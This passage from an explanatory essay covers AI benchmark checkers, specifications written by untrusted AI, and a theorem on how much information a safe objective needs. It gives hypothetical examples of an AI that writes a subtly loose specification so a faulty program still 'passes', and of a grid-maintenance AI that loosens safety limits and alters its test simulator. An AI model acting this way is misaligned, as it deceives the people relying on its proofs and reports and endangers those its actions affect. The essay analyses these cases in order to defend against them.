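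Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, describes the same difficulty in Terminal Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. Many faulty checking programs were "built backwards from one answer". He recommends watching how different agents attempt a task and extending the checker when an unexpected approach turns out to be right. This is laborious, and he notes that tightening the instructions to permit fewer approaches is usually simpler. Tighter instructions are fair to the agents, who know what the checker will accept. But they could also exclude good solutions for someone who only wants the task done, just to make the checker easier to write.

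### When an AI writes the specification

Few people write a full page of precise requirements before giving an AI agent a task. When Bercovich sees such a page, an AI has usually written it and nobody has checked the details, so it can be "perfectly well specified and still wrong".

An untrusted AI that writes both the specification and the program could exploit this. Asked to sort school applications, it might require only that the output be in order of priority, have the same length as the input, and contain the same set of records. If one family's application appears twice in the file by accident, the AI's program could drop the duplicate and insert a second copy of someone else's application, like the output 1, 1, 3 in the sorting table. The AI could still provide a valid proof that the program meets its specification, and the asker might mistake that for proof that the program sorts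 correctly.

One defence is to test the specification before anyone writes the program, by checking that it accepts some correct outputs and rejects some wrong ones. This finds only the errors that somebody thinks to test for. Bercovich's standard for a well-specified task is that if two experts each write a checker from the description, any solution that passes one should pass the other. This suggests a broader check, in which an asker has two people formalise the same request separately, then uses a program to search for outputs on which the two versions disagree. If one version required the "same set of values" and the other required "each value as often as in the input", the search would soon produce 1, 1, 3. Agreement between two AI models would be weaker evidence, since models can overlook the same errors, just as they shared preferences among sources in the study by Song and colleagues.

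AI reviewers can also cause over-specification. In one of Bercovich's examples, an AI judge flagged some instructions as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. Someone who accepted every suggestion like this would end up with a long list of conditions, most of them pointless and some harmful.

Writing seL4's abstract specification took about 1.5% of the total effort, not counting later corrections, which suggests a better division of labour. People could write the specification themselves and leave the program and its proof to an AI they don't trust. They would have to settle questions such as the scheduler's policy in the specification, because the AI would settle any they left open.

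### How much information a safe objective needs

A sorting specification can be short because it covers only a list. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the much harder case of an AI that acts in the world. Its designers give it a fixed objective that scores every outcome. The AI knows its environment well and takes the course with the highest expected score. Since nobody can write down everything they value, the score only approximates what the designers want.

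They prove that, under certain assumptions, an objective that leads to acceptable results must carry at least this much information about the designers' preferences:

bits of information ≥ D / a

Here a is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. It is the probability that a capable AI could bring that outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the required performance, s, lies above the performance r that one could expect from pursuing an objective unrelated to human wishes:

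D = s log₂(s/r) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − r))

More exactly, r is the average result of the best such unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. If s is 0.5 and r is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

The simplest case in the proof shows why the two quantities combine in this way. There are a million possible situations, each allowing a different set of outcomes. In every set, the objective must give an acceptable outcome the top score, and knowing which outcomes are acceptable in one set doesn't help with the others. The designers must therefore supply about 4 bits for each situation, or about 4 million bits in total. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more information. For an AI that maintains a company's software,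 they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

This depends heavily on assuming that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Under that assumption, knowing that one bridge collapse is bad would not tell anyone that a nearly identical collapse is bad too. Human values are not independent in this way, and a phrase as short as "nobody dies" covers a vast number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, with independence only between groups. In the example above, if the AI could reach some member of one such group in half of all environments, the minimum would fall from 4 million bits to 8 bits.

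They doubt that grouping would help so much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments. This is reasonable for small groups of nearly identical outcomes, but less convincing for a broad group such as "nobody dies", since some outcome of that kind is nearly always attainable even when most particular ones are not. The theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is attainable.

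Even if all the assumptions held, the result would apply only to a very capable AI that pursues a fixed objective by whatever means work best. Under the same conditions, an AI that acted at random would do little harm, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an objective with very little information can still lead to some improvement if the designers limit how hard the AI optimises. The result would not apply to a sorting program's specification, because any program that passes it is correct, however cleverly the answerer searched for it.

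The theorem matters when the AI can affect the circumstances in which people judge it. In an example from the paper, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

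Excluding disasters is also a different task from narrowing the answers to one. If one of a thousand bridge designs is disastrous and somebody knows why, a single condition removes it and leaves the other 999. Ten conditions written without that knowledge could rule out every design except the disastrous one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep correcting the objective while the AI works, and that the AI ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. The designers could then add each condition when they discover a reason for it, instead of trying to think of them all at the start.
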